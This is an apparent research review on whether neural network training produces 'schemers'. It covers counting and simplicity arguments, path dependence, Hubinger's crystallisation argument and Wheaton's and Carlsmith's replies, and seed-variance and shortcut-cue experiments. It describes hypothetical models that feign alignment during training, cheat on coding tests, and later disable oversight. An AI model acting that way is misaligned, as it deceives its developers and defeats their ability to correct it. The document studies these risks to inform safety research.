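Hubinger's comparison assumes that a model's objective could be swapped for another while the rest of the model stays the same. Belrose and Pope think this assumption makes counting goals seem more reasonable than counting functions. The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed that the principle of indifference applies only to variables that explain the others. If a model's goal explained its behaviour, his rule might allow counting goals but not behaviours.

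They call the view that goals come first *goal realism* and reject it. On their own view, *goal reductionism*, a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and a goal is people's description of the resulting pattern. They argue that a fully general planner would be inefficient, because it would have to keep information that is useless for its present task but might be useful for another goal.

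Even an explicit objective may not describe what a system does. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for several surgical plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice suit and picks the one with the lowest score. If it asked for vastly more plans, it would find ones that exploit errors in the scoring, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, but it would not blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling surgery. The example makes it plausible that an inner objective can be harmless, but this system only ranks plans, whereas a schemer would have to reason about its own training.

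Belrose and Pope also discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Frogs snap at flies, but snapping at small black dots would have fed their ancestors equally well, so natural selection seems unable to determine which of the two a frog is aiming at. They reply that selection only has to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. That answer works for frogs as long as the dots they meet are flies, but it is less reassuring for a model that gets opportunities in deployment that it never had in training.

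Carlsmith replied that explicit goals explain a lot of human behaviour, as when someone books a flight to New York because they want to go there. He agreed that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if models had goals only in a loose sense. So this part of the critique bears mostly on whether future models will have the kind of goals that scheming requires, and less on which goals such models would have.

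### Three motives with the same training record

The *behavioral selection model*, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed in December 2025, starts from what training rewards instead of from a count. It describes an AI as a set of *cognitive patterns*, which are whatever inside the AI drives its choices, and draws a causal graph of what those choices lead to. For example, writing code that passes a test leads to reward. Reward strengthens the pattern behind that choice, giving it more influence on the AI in deployment, which might eventually bring long-term power. A pattern is most likely to survive if the choices it drives in training do the most to secure its influence in deployment.

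*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes three families of motivation that can do this as well as possible. *Fitness-seekers* want influence in deployment or something shortly before it in the graph, such as reward. *Schemers* want something that this influence would bring about. *Kludges* are mixtures of narrower drives, such as pleasing the user and getting tests to pass, that together produce the same behaviour.

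If one course of action does the most to get a pattern selected, schemers, fitness-seekers and kludges all take it. For example, when cheating on a coding test earns the most reward, an ideal member of each family cheats. They behave differently in deployment, where a schemer may try to disable oversight, while a fitness-seeker may find inventive ways to score well on the task in front of it. A kludge is less likely to carry out a new kind of elaborate plan, because its drives fit the situations it encountered in training.

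Which family emerges depends on what Mallen calls *implicit priors*, which include the inductive biases of training. Fitness-seekers and schemers each have one goal that applies in every context, so a preference for simplicity might favour either of them over a kludge of drives. Counting arguments don't obviously favour schemers, since many different mixtures of drives could produce the same behaviour. Kludges also resemble the collections of habits that Belrose and Pope expect.

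The model leaves out how reflection and deliberation might change a system's motives after training has produced them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, raised this objection, and Mallen has since accepted it and thinks reflection and deliberation may be the main cause of AI motives. Much of what people want comes from their culture rather than directly from what helped their ancestors survive. AI motives may likewise keep changing in deployment, especially if systems gain lasting memory and better ways to communicate with each other, so even a correct forecast of what training selects could become outdated.

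### What would make these arguments predictive

All of these arguments need the same missing quantity, which is a measured prior over the relevant algorithms. Let w(A) be the probability that a given training process would produce algorithm A if nothing but its inductive biases mattered. Among models that fit the training data equally well, the odds of getting a schemer are

(sum of w(A) over all schemers) / (sum of w(A) over all other models)

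The strict counting argument sets every w(A) equal, while Hubinger's argument makes w(A) depend on the length of the objective. Belrose and Pope expect the biases of real networks to give schemers very low values of w(A). Evidence about w(A) could show which of these three views is closest to the truth.

The prior over functions can't separate models that behave identically, so researchers would have to examine a network's internals to identify which algorithm it runs. Measurements of local volume can distinguish networks that behave alike, so researchers could use them to compare a model deliberately trained to scheme with an honest one. But this would compare only one example of each, and the odds depend on the total volume of all schemers and all alternatives. The models would also have to be capable of scheming, so they would probably be far larger than those Scherlis and Belrose measured.

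## What is path dependence, and which goals can training reach step by step?

Counting and simplicity arguments leave out the fact that SGD builds a model in small steps. If what forms early changes what can form later, we can't predict whether training will produce a goal just from how simple or common that goal is.

Hubinger and Hebbar's *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022) defines *path dependence* as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training. When path dependence is high, small changes to training can greatly change how the final model behaves in new situations. When it is low, similar training processes produce much the same model, so a prior and the training data are enough to predict the result. Hubinger and Hebbar mostly take no position on whether path dependence is high or low in real training.

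Their diagrams show how either could happen. Suppose a network can first learn feature A or feature B. A makes it easier to learn C, B makes it easier to learn D, and a network that has learned either C or D doesn't need the other. If C belongs to an honest model and D to a schemer, the outcome may depend on whether A or B forms first. But if a later feature, E, destroys both C and D, all the runs end in the same place, and a researcher who found C halfway through would have been wrong to feel reassured. The outcome can also depend on when developers stop training, because a network with D might have moved to C if training had continued.

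### Claims that need not go together

Path dependence, as Hubinger and Hebbar use the term, is a cluster of claims that they suspect are correlated. The main ones are:

- **Variation between runs.** Runs that differ only in their random seed give different models.
- **Distinct clusters.** The differences fall into a few types and not along a continuous range. For example, every model answers either all of five related questions with "yes" or all of them with "no".
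- **Survival of circuits.** Circuits here are groups of connected units that do a particular job. Those that form early are still doing it at the end.
- **Prediction.** Someone who inspects the half-trained model can tell how the finished one will turn out.
- **Early intervention.** A small change early on, such as a few special training examples, has a lasting effect.
- **No closed-form bias.** No formula, such as "count the gates", ranks the possible finished models. Predicting the result means working out what forms first, what forms next given that, and so on.

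Carlsmith objects that putting all of these under one heading is confusing. Whether a new seed changes the result is a separate question from whether the result depends on SGD having to build the model in some order. Suppose two functions fit the training data and each has half the probability under the prior. A process that drew finished networks at random would produce each function half the time, so its runs would vary even though no path was involved. Hubinger cites fine-tuning runs that generalised differently as evidence of high path dependence, but the random sampling that Mingard and colleagues tested could also produce such variation.

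Runs can also agree when the result depends on the order in which things are built. Evolution seems to have great difficulty making wheels, perhaps because a partly formed wheel is useless (though wheels may also just work badly in most natural environments). If that first explanation is right, evolution could run a thousand times without producing a wheel, and the order of construction would still explain why every run agreed. Agreement between ordinary training runs also doesn't show that a deliberate intervention would fail, because random seeds may never produce anything like the change a developer could make on purpose.

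Networks that learn tasks in different orders can also come to behave alike while still differing internally. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of image classifiers that started from identical parameters and learned the same tasks in opposite orders, then gave both networks the same further training. Afterwards, 16 of 20 pairs met a criterion, set in advance, for matching behaviour. Their internal representations still showed a measurable trace of the earlier order, and matched networks disagreed on about 3.1% of their predictions. Whether this counts as high path dependence depends on whether one cares about average accuracy, individual predictions or internal representations.

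Even within one model, some early circuits are more likely to survive training than others. *Features* here are recurring patterns of activity that a separate tool picks out of a network. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) tracks the features present at step 1,000 of 143,000 through the rest of training in Pythia language models. In a model with 160 million parameters, 43% of the most broadly active quarter of these features survived, compared with 0.6% of the most narrowly active quarter. A feature is not a goal, but if the pattern carries over to goals, an early habit that applies almost everywhere would be more likely to last than one that rarely comes up.

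### Early tests, early interventions and other laboratories

If early properties persist, developers can test a model while it is still simple enough to understand and expect the result to hold later. Hubinger and Hebbar give the example of a method that can confirm a model answers questions honestly, but only while the model is below a certain level of intelligence. Such a method would be very valuable if honesty, once established, survived further training. If late training replaces most of the early structure, passing the test is weak evidence about the finished model.

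Even if tests reliably detect a bad goal partway through training, developers may fail to remove it. They might train against it with examples designed to expose it, a method known as *adversarial training*. This could change the model's behavior only superficially, and later training could then undo that change while the original goal remains.

Even if early events in training matter a great deal, it is uncertain when to test a model. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) reports an experiment in which a network developed the main frequency of its eventual solution within three passes through the data. But that network learned only one representation, and the paper predicts that each feature in a larger model will have its own sensitive period, whenever the feature begins to form. If so, the order of the data could influence the model throughout training, and testing only at the start would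 miss most of that period.

With high path dependence, two companies could follow broadly the same recipe and get models with different goals because of details that neither thought important. They might then have to copy a safe procedure very exactly. A close link between a model's goals and its abilities could help, because a careless copy would then also produce a noticeably less capable model. With low path dependence, small changes would neither spoil a safe recipe nor fix an unsafe one, and early interventions would do little to steer the result. Low path dependence would also make it more realistic to build a chosen prior, such as a preference for small circuits, into training.

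### Simple goals that training may not find

A goal is *reachable* from a given starting point if SGD can get there through small changes that each improve performance. Random noise lets SGD make some changes that don't improve performance, so the boundary between reachable and unreachable goals isn't sharp. A goal that is very simple to describe may still be unreachable if its parts are useless until all of them are present.

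Suppose a skill needs four parts, a, b, c and d, each with a strength between 0 and 1, and the network's score is the product of those strengths. When the other three are at full strength, a small increase in a raises the score by the same amount. When the other three are all at 0.01, it raises the score by a millionth as much (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). The gradient for a is then close to zero, so SGD barely changes it. If the score were the sum of the four strengths instead, each part would improve at full speed from the beginning.

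*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) studies such circuits in language models. Its theory assumes that a circuit with several jointly necessary parts provides no benefit until they are all in place, so only random fluctuation between batches can bring the last parts together. In its measurements, the target skill hardly improved before the circuit formed, while parts that were useful on their own appeared early. The theory rests on an unproved premise about SGD in transformers, but the observation supports the idea that training builds complicated structures from pieces that were already useful for something else.

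Reachability also depends on where training starts. Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026), in *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, trained transformers to produce sequences that alternate between two numbers, such as "5 42 5 42". After five updates from random parameters, the output scored an average of 0.062 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They then used *meta-learning* to tune the starting parameters so that the network could quickly learn any sequence of this type. With these parameters, the average score was 1.00 after one update. The architecture and the target functions were the same, so the difference came from the starting parameters. Ordinary networks can learn such functions too, but may need hundreds or thousands of updates, so calling a function "unreachable" often means only that training will end before the network learns it.

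People have often been wrong about what small steps can't reach. Some once argued, for example, that eyes could not have evolved gradually. With billions of parameters, there may nearly always be some route along which performance keeps improving, and Hubinger and Carlsmith both mention this as a reason to doubt that the path matters much. Carlsmith replies that evolution also works in a space with very many dimensions. He guesses that the path does matter and that this makes schemers more likely, because he thinks a direct comparison of finished models favours models that aren't schemers.

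### Hubinger's race between goals and knowledge

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger gives a separate argument for expecting schemers that assumes high path dependence. He compares kinds of models by how many changes training must make to produce each one and how much each change improves performance. He supposes that early in training, a model learns proxies that serve as its goals, along with some knowledge of the world. As before, he assumes that training is varied enough that the model must eventually understand exactly what its developers want.

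For a model to become internally aligned, its proxies would have to become perfect before it learns how its training works. Hubinger thinks this order is very unlikely. Each correction to a proxy helps less than the one before, because the remaining errors matter in fewer situations. Additions to the model's knowledge have diminishing returns too, so SGD should improve both together instead of perfecting one first. If anything, he expects knowledge to come first, because in hard tasks it is easy to find something correlated with success but hard to understand the world well enough to achieve it.

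The model will therefore know things about what its developers want that its goals don't reflect. SGD can improve performance by connecting that knowledge to the model's actions, for example by replacing its proxy goals with a pointer to the developers' wishes. This could happen gradually, as a new circuit proves more accurate than the old ones and takes over their role in decisions.

But the pointer has to be right. Hubinger compares the model to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees. This usually leads it to follow its mother, but the rule fails if it sees a human first. Learning that the human is not its mother doesn't help, because the duckling is trying to follow the first thing it saw, not its mother. SGD has to correct the rule itself, one failure at a time, so the path is long, with diminishing returns.

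Hubinger argues that the path to a schemer is much shorter. SGD only has to change the model's goal from "gold coins in this episode" to "gold coins for all time". The model can already plan, so it then behaves as its developers want during training, using everything it knows about their wishes. After that, its goal no longer affects its performance, so training doesn't correct it. He calls this *crystallisation*.

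He considers only the most plausible path he can think of for each kind of model and admits that there are others. The argument also assumes a complicated training objective. If developers train a model only to make accurate predictions, it might adopt that goal early, before it reaches a point where it understands the objective but has different goals, which is when scheming would help it perform well in training.

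If the model already understands what its developers want, Carlsmith finds it hard to see why SGD can't give it that goal directly, instead of moving it through a series of imperfect pointers. Hubinger's three kinds of model also leave out one that simply wants reward in the current episode. Such a model would use its knowledge of training as fully as a schemer would, so the gap between knowledge and goals doesn't by itself favour schemers.

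### If the model grasps the intended goal first

Wheaton (2023), in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, also argues from the order of events, but reaches the opposite conclusion. A schemer must pursue goals, have goals that extend beyond the current episode, and understand the goal its developers intend it to learn. It also needs *situational awareness*, which means knowing that it is a model in training and how its actions affect the way training changes it. Wheaton thinks a model will understand the intended goal early enough to keep the other three conditions from producing a schemer.

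A model may try to follow instructions within ethical limits but misunderstand some of those limits. Its goal is then its own idea of what the developers want, so it has no other goal to protect. When the misunderstanding lowers its reward, SGD corrects that idea, which also improves the goal. A model that wants paperclips could have the same misunderstanding, but it can follow its idea of the developers' wishes as a means of getting paperclips later. Each correction then improves that idea without changing the goal.

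Language models learn concepts such as "following instructions" in pretraining, before fine-tuning gives them any strong goals, and developers can state what they want in the prompt from the first step of fine-tuning. Wheaton sees no reason for SGD to build a separate proxy when it can use an existing concept. He also expects developers to start with short tasks, because these are easier to train. A model that did acquire a proxy would then be unable to scheme for a long time, and during that time, training on examples where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behavior could still correct it.

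Wheaton and Hubinger agree more than their conclusions suggest, since both expect a model's knowledge to develop faster than its goals. Hubinger expects the model to have proxy goals already when it gains this knowledge, so the quickest way for training to use the knowledge is to extend those goals' time horizon. Wheaton expects the knowledge to come before the model has goals worth preserving, in which case it is quicker for training to point the model at the intended goal.

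His second argument is about whether training can reach scheming step by step. A model schemes only if it has both long-term goals and situational awareness. As in the product of four strengths, increasing either one brings no gain from scheming while the other is missing. A slightly longer horizon may even lower the model's reward. A model that cares about this episode and the next might give up one coin now to get two later, and training would penalise it for the lost coin.

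This argument works only if nothing else produces the two ingredients separately. Hubinger expects situational awareness to become useful by itself, because an agent that acts in the world plans better if it knows what it is. Carlsmith adds that a capable model may be close to situational awareness after pretraining alone, since it has read so much about how people build AI systems. Developers also have good reasons to train models on long projects, so they may produce both ingredients for ordinary purposes. Wheaton would reply that by then the model should already have the right goal.

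Wheaton, a reader of the essay, doubts that fine-tuning is the stage to worry about. Wheaton argues that moving from "predict this text well" to "predict the fine-tuning text well" is a small change, whereas starting to scheme is a large one, so a fine-tuned model that schemes most likely started during pretraining. Wheaton considers that very unlikely too, because the model would have to value the distant time after training more than everything it could get before then.

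### The nearest goal that earns full reward

In one of the two ways Carlsmith says a schemer's goal could arise, a model happens to acquire a long-term goal that does well in training, then starts scheming once it understands its situation. Developers can try to prevent this before the model has situational awareness by offering it a choice between a coin now and more coins after the episode, and penalising it for waiting. Once it has situational awareness, it may take the coin now just to pass the test. Developers also may not think of every long-term goal worth testing for, and may not know when situational awareness begins.

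In the other case, which he calls the *nearest max-reward goal* story, SGD creates the long-term goal because that goal leads to scheming. When the model comes to understand its training, its goal probably doesn't earn full reward, but the model already knows everything it would need to know to scheme. If the smallest change that earns full reward turns the model into a schemer, SGD will tend to make that change.

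There are many schemer-like goals, which is some reason to expect that one of them is close to the model's current goal. But training has been pushing the model towards the intended goal, so that goal may be close too. Suppose a model trained to collect gold coins has learned to collect round gold things. It would earn full reward if it became stricter about what counts as a coin, and that may be a smaller change than starting to care about round gold things for all time. Schemer-like goals also depend on the same change. If the model starts with a goal limited to the episode, all of them require a longer time horizon, and if that change is difficult, having many such goals doesn't make it easier.

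Carlsmith mainly doubts that SGD could make the change gradually. Lengthening the horizon a little may bring no benefit, and removing the limit altogether may require a large change to the parameters. He imagines a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family, and asks whether any tiny adjustment to the man's synapses would make him care about the distant future instead. This seems unlikely, partly because the man's habits and tastes all fit his present life. If a model's goals are similarly bound up with its skills, changing those goals might require changing many parts of the model at once.

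In one experiment by Tenenbaum and McCoy, such a swap was easy. They took the parameters of a network adapted to alternate between 1 and 5, added those of a network adapted for 2 and 6, and subtracted those of one adapted for 2 and 5. The resulting network alternated between 1 and 6, although nobody had trained it to. If a model stored "coins" and "this episode" this separately, it might be easy to change one and keep the other. However, the effect was much less robust in networks with only ordinary pretraining, and a pair of numbers is very different from a goal.

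Another route avoids the problem of gradual change. If one weak drive among many already aims at something beyond the episode and causes a little scheming, SGD can strengthen it step by step, with each step earning more reward. Carlsmith considers the whole story a substantive reason for some extra worry about schemers, but not a decisive one.

### Where experiments could decide

Much of this disagreement concerns events during training that researchers could in principle observe.

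| Claim | Who relies on it or doubts it | What researchers could measure |
|---|---|---|
| A model has a stable proxy goal before it understands the intended one | Hubinger assumes it, Wheaton denies it | The order in which goals and concepts appear in saved copies from different stages of training |
| Correcting a proxy or a pointer takes many separate steps | Hubinger relies on it, Carlsmith questions it | How many distinguishing examples it takes to correct a model that already has the right concept |
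| A slightly longer time horizon raises reward | The gradual form of the nearest-goal story needs it, Wheaton denies it, Carlsmith doubts it | Reward in otherwise similar models with slightly different horizons |
| A goal can change while skills stay the same | Hubinger's short path needs it, Carlsmith doubts it | Whether a small change to the parameters redirects a model without making it less capable |

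The first measurement is the hardest because a model can have a concept without using it as a goal, so finding the concept inside the network wouldn't show whether it is a goal. The third is easier to run in a small game, but it would have to include models that understand their training, since a longer horizon helps only if it leads them to cooperate with it.

The results may also apply only to the training process that produced them. In the comments on Hubinger and Hebbar's post, one reader objected to asking whether we live in a "world" of high or low path dependence, since some training processes are probably highly path-dependent and others are not. The reader added that low path dependence is much harder to establish because it requires showing that two models are equivalent on practically all inputs. One of the post's authors agreed with the objection and saw an opportunity in it,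 since developers could choose how much path dependence they want if it varies with the training process. A comment on *Speculation on Path-Dependance in Large Language Models* similarly separates existing studies of fine-tuning from those of pretraining.

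## How much do repeated training runs differ?

Researchers can measure how much chance affects training by repeating the same procedure several times and changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Any differences between the finished networks then come from chance.

Ordinary test scores can hide these differences, because test examples usually come from the same source as the training examples. Suppose two networks learn rules that agree on 99% of such examples but disagree on every example of some unusual kind. Their test scores can differ by at most one percentage point, but their scores on the unusual examples can differ by as much as 100. Seed studies therefore often also test networks on a *diagnostic set*, examples on which rival rules give different answers. The CoinRun levels with a moved coin serve the same purpose.

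### A hundred copies of one model

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) reports 100 fine-tuning runs of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Each run started from the same pretrained model and trained it on the same data to decide whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small output layer.

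The diagnostic set included examples designed to catch a network that answers "yes" whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first. Such a network would conclude from "the doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor.

| Examples | Lowest accuracy | Mean | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| All traps of this kind | 5% | 28% | 55% |
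| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Extra phrase ("the judge behind the manager") | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Passive sentences | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Guessing would score 50% on the traps, so most of the networks tended to follow the shortcut, some far more often than others. Nearly all of them followed it every time on passive sentences. The 100 runs therefore shared a strong bias on one kind of sentence, while chance had a large effect on another.

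Some of the spread between seeds can come from small test sets. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tunings each of two sizes of BERT on another language task. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the paper estimates that this would be only 0.21 with unlimited test examples. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation was real. Test-set noise can't explain McCoy and colleagues' result either. If every network had a true accuracy of 19% on swapped sentences, even a test with only 100 of them would give a standard deviation of about 4 points, whereas the actual figure was 17.

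### When the data don't settle the answer

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do about equally well on new data from the training source. Those models may still behave very differently on data from other sources.

They distinguish this from a conflict between the training data and the intended use. In one collection of skin photographs, doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they thought were cancerous. A network does better on those data by using the ink, so repeated runs should all learn to use it. If a flawed rule and the right one fit the training data equally well, different runs may learn different rules.

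D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier. Accuracy on ordinary images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated images it was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A network's accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy on distorted ones. The problem persisted with pretraining. Across 30 fine-tunings of a larger pretrained network, the standard deviation was 0.09 points on ordinary images and 1.9 on low-contrast ones. Some unfamiliar inputs separate the runs less. On photographs of objects in unusual settings, the first network's standard deviation was only about twice that on ordinary images.

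Different results across seeds are evidence of underspecification, but matching results don't rule it out. In the original CoinRun, the data fit "get the coin" and "go right" equally well, yet Langosco and colleagues saw the same failure with several seeds. When all the runs agree, the data may allow only one result, or an inductive bias may favor one of several results that fit the data. More runs of the same procedure can't distinguish between these explanations.

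### Do the runs fall into types?

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for distinct groups among McCoy and colleagues' networks. They mixed the parameters of two networks in varying proportions, such as 90% of one and 10% of the other, and measured each mixture's loss on ordinary examples. If the loss stays low at every proportion, a straight low-loss path connects the two networks.

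They compared the five networks that did best on the word-overlap traps with the five that did worst. The loss generally stayed low along paths between networks in the same group but rose sharply along paths between the groups. When they sorted all the networks into two clusters by the height of these barriers, a network's cluster predicted its behaviour on the traps far better than the flatness of its solution did. The larger cluster had its own shortcut, based on grammatical structure. Its networks tended to classify "the artist slept" as following from "if the artist slept, the actor ran". Networks in the smaller cluster treated a sentence more like an unordered list of words.

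On a second task, recognising duplicate questions, networks near the edge of the smaller cluster could drift into the larger one late in training, while those near the centre of either cluster became more firmly settled there. Juneja and colleagues suggest that researchers may therefore be able to predict a network's final strategy early in training. Such early predictability is one of the claims grouped under path dependence.

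The two clusters may still belong to one connected region, because curved low-loss paths usually connect trained networks even where straight ones don't. The split into clusters may also be specific to certain language tasks, since earlier work on image classifiers had mostly found every run in a single cluster.

### Evidence that runs converge

Grokking is the late and often sudden switch from memorising to generalising. It can wipe out circuits that formed earlier, so *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* lists it as one reason to expect low path dependence. In modular addition, a network can end up answering every possible question correctly. All runs that do so compute the same function, whatever they memorised on the way, because each question has only one correct answer.

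Networks can compute the same function with different algorithms. Zhong, Liu and colleagues showed this for modular addition in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). Some of their networks placed the numbers around a circle and added the two angles. Others used the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 and 3 have the same sum as 12 and 4, and the midpoint of each pair lies in the direction of 2, so the direction gives the answer. Small changes to a network's settings or starting parameters could change which method it learned.

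Language models offer another example of convergence. An *induction head* is a part of a transformer that looks for an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. One researcher who studied how these heads form, commenting on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, counts them as evidence against path dependence because they appear suddenly and at about the same point in training across many model sizes and architectures. But he has also found that the timing is very sensitive to how a model encodes word positions. Even where the timing is similar, it is weak evidence about goals, since induction heads are generally useful and models with different goals would all benefit from them.

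### Language models trained from scratch

Most of these fine-tuning studies start every run from the same pretrained model, so they don't measure the effect of chance during pretraining. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, using nine new seeds for each size, for a total of 50 runs including the original Pythia models. Accuracy was generally consistent between seeds. The only two outliers were runs at the largest size, and both had sudden jumps in loss.

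Individual answers agreed less well. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. On two sets of science questions, κ between seeds settled at about 0.5. With four equally popular options, two seeds with that κ would give the same answer about 62% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. These are weak models, so some of the disagreement may be different guesses on questions that neither model can answer.

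The internal statistics of the two unusual runs differed from those of the other runs long before their accuracy fell. But van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final accuracy reliably, so early differences may not be much use for forecasting, at least with the statistics they tried.

Larger models may differ less between training runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The models became more alike early in training, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never did. (The broad phases of training also seem robust, since Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, found the same sequence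 under several orders of the data.) But convergence was stronger for common words than for rare ones. Models can therefore look similar on average over ordinary text but still differ in unusual situations, where rival goals are most likely to produce different behavior.

### Two peaks

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, with 80 seeds for each setting. The training examples fitted two rules, moving the main auxiliary verb to the front or moving the first one. Both rules turn "my unicorn does move" into "does my unicorn move?" They give different results for "the unicorn that can fly does sing", where the main-auxiliary rule, which is correct, moves "does" and the simpler rule moves "can".

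In one comparison, 90% of the other sentences in the training data favoured the correct rule. Three-layer networks scored around 70% on the sentences that separate the rules, and few reached 100%. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger networks applied a rule more consistently, but chance still affected which rule they learned. Even when all the other sentences favoured the correct rule, networks trained from some seeds learned the wrong one.

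For large models, so many full training runs would be too expensive. Zhao and colleagues instead took a pretrained model with 500 million parameters, randomised its final attention layer and its output layer, and trained it further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. They repeated this 80 times for each proportion of questions. With 5% multiple-choice questions, most runs never learned to answer in the required format. With 10%, the runs split into a group near 0% accuracy and a group at or above the 25% that guessing would give. With more than 20%, all 80 runs learned the format. A model three times as large learned it consistently with only 10%.

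The distribution of training loss across seeds had a single smooth peak, so it did not reveal the split. The result concerns a skill, and more data or a larger model removed the variation. The grammar experiment is closer to the problem of rival goals because both rules fit the training examples and a larger network can follow either perfectly.

### Seeds in safety research

Few studies that compare random seeds test behaviour that matters for alignment. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that such comparisons are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), fine-tuning made models substantially more harmful with every seed, but the amount varied. The largest difference was in a model with about a billion parameters, which scored 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness depending on the seed. A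 single run could therefore have given a misleading estimate of the size of the change, though not its direction. Seeds can differ more in reinforcement learning. In one game from *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), most seeds learned to earn higher rewards, but two ended at the level of an agent that always defects.

Safety papers often use only a few runs. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), for example, reports the mean of three. If two runs score 100% and one scores 0%, the mean is 67%, which describes none of them. Three runs can also miss a bad outcome. If one run in ten goes wrong, three runs will all look fine 73% of the time, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. *SHARD* (2026) drew several answers from each of two finished models because retraining every model was too expensive.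 This measures randomness in a model's answers but not in its training.

Running many seeds tests only one training recipe. This matters for *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more broadly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a different solution. They found no strong runs that fitted the narrow data about as well and stayed better aligned overall. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that seemingly minor properties of the training data greatly affected both the misalignment and its reversal. A result can therefore recur with every seed but disappear when another developer prepares the data slightly differently.

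These experiments measure goals only indirectly. They count wrong answers, harmful replies or rewards, and researchers infer which rule a model learned when different rules would give different results on the test. Developers may have no test that distinguishes a schemer from an honest model. If half the seeds produced an honest model and half produced a perfect schemer, every run could score the same on every test, and the measured variation between seeds would then be zero.

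## Which of several cues does a network learn to follow?

Some differences between trained networks come from the random seed. But sometimes nearly every seed gives the same result, as when almost all of the fine-tuned BERT models followed the word-overlap shortcut on passive sentences. Something must then make the shortcut easier to learn than the intended rule. To find out what, researchers build datasets with several *cues*, which are properties of the input that a network could use to work out the answer. The cues predict the answer equally well in training, and the researchers then test the network on inputs where the cues predict different answers.

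### Colour against shape

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest version of this design. Suppose every square in the training images is red, every ellipse green and every triangle blue, and a network has to sort the images into these three groups. It can do so perfectly using either colour or shape, so its answer for a red triangle shows which one it learned. A network that goes only by colour gets all nine combinations of colour and shape right if they are labelled by colour, but only three if they are labelled by shape.

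The test used four cues at once: colour, size, shape and orientation. All three kinds of network tested, including a transformer, scored close to 100% when colour counted as correct. On every other cue, two of them scored no better than the 33.3% that a purely colour-based network would score. Ten random starting points gave nearly the same results, and without colour, size became the main cue. On photographs of faces, networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. None of these three cues fully accounted for the networks' accuracy on images like those in training, so the networks probably also used an unlabelled cue.

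Scimeca and colleagues explain the ranking by description complexity. They looked for the smallest network of one type that could learn each cue, and needed about 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape. Even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. If random parameters mostly give simple functions, as the bound on P(f) suggests, colour-based solutions should be much more common than the others. They also disturbed the parameters of trained networks and retrained them. Networks that had used colour went back to it even after large disturbances, while networks that had used another cue drifted towards colour. In this test, though, shape ranked ahead of size, the reverse of their order by parameter count.

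A simpler way to predict which cue a network will follow is to look at the network before training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested how well a linear readout could recover colour, shape and texture from the internal activity of an untrained network. Colour was the easiest to recover, then shape, then texture. When two cues predicted the label equally well, training favoured them in the same order. The less favoured cue sometimes became harder to recover than before training, even though it predicted every label.

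How easy a cue is to use depends on the images as well as the network. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, usually classify by texture rather than shape, the reverse of what Hermann and Lampinen found with their artificial images.

### When the less reliable cue wins

In most real data, some cues are more reliable than others. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the answer, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it from the input. A network can learn to follow a very available cue even if another cue is more predictive.

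In an earlier small experiment by Hermann and Lampinen, networks relied more on an easy cue that matched the label 80% of the time than on a difficult cue that matched it 90% of the time. The networks could obtain the difficult cue only by combining several inputs.

Hermann and colleagues independently varied how predictive and how available each cue was. Each cue in their artificial data was a number that tended to be positive for one class and negative for the other, and they made a cue more available by multiplying it by a larger factor before mixing it into the input. When the factor for an 85% predictive cue was 64 times the factor for a 90% predictive cue, networks relied on the less predictive cue more than the best possible classifier would. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and small in linear ones. In images, making an object larger had the same effect as increasing the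 factor.

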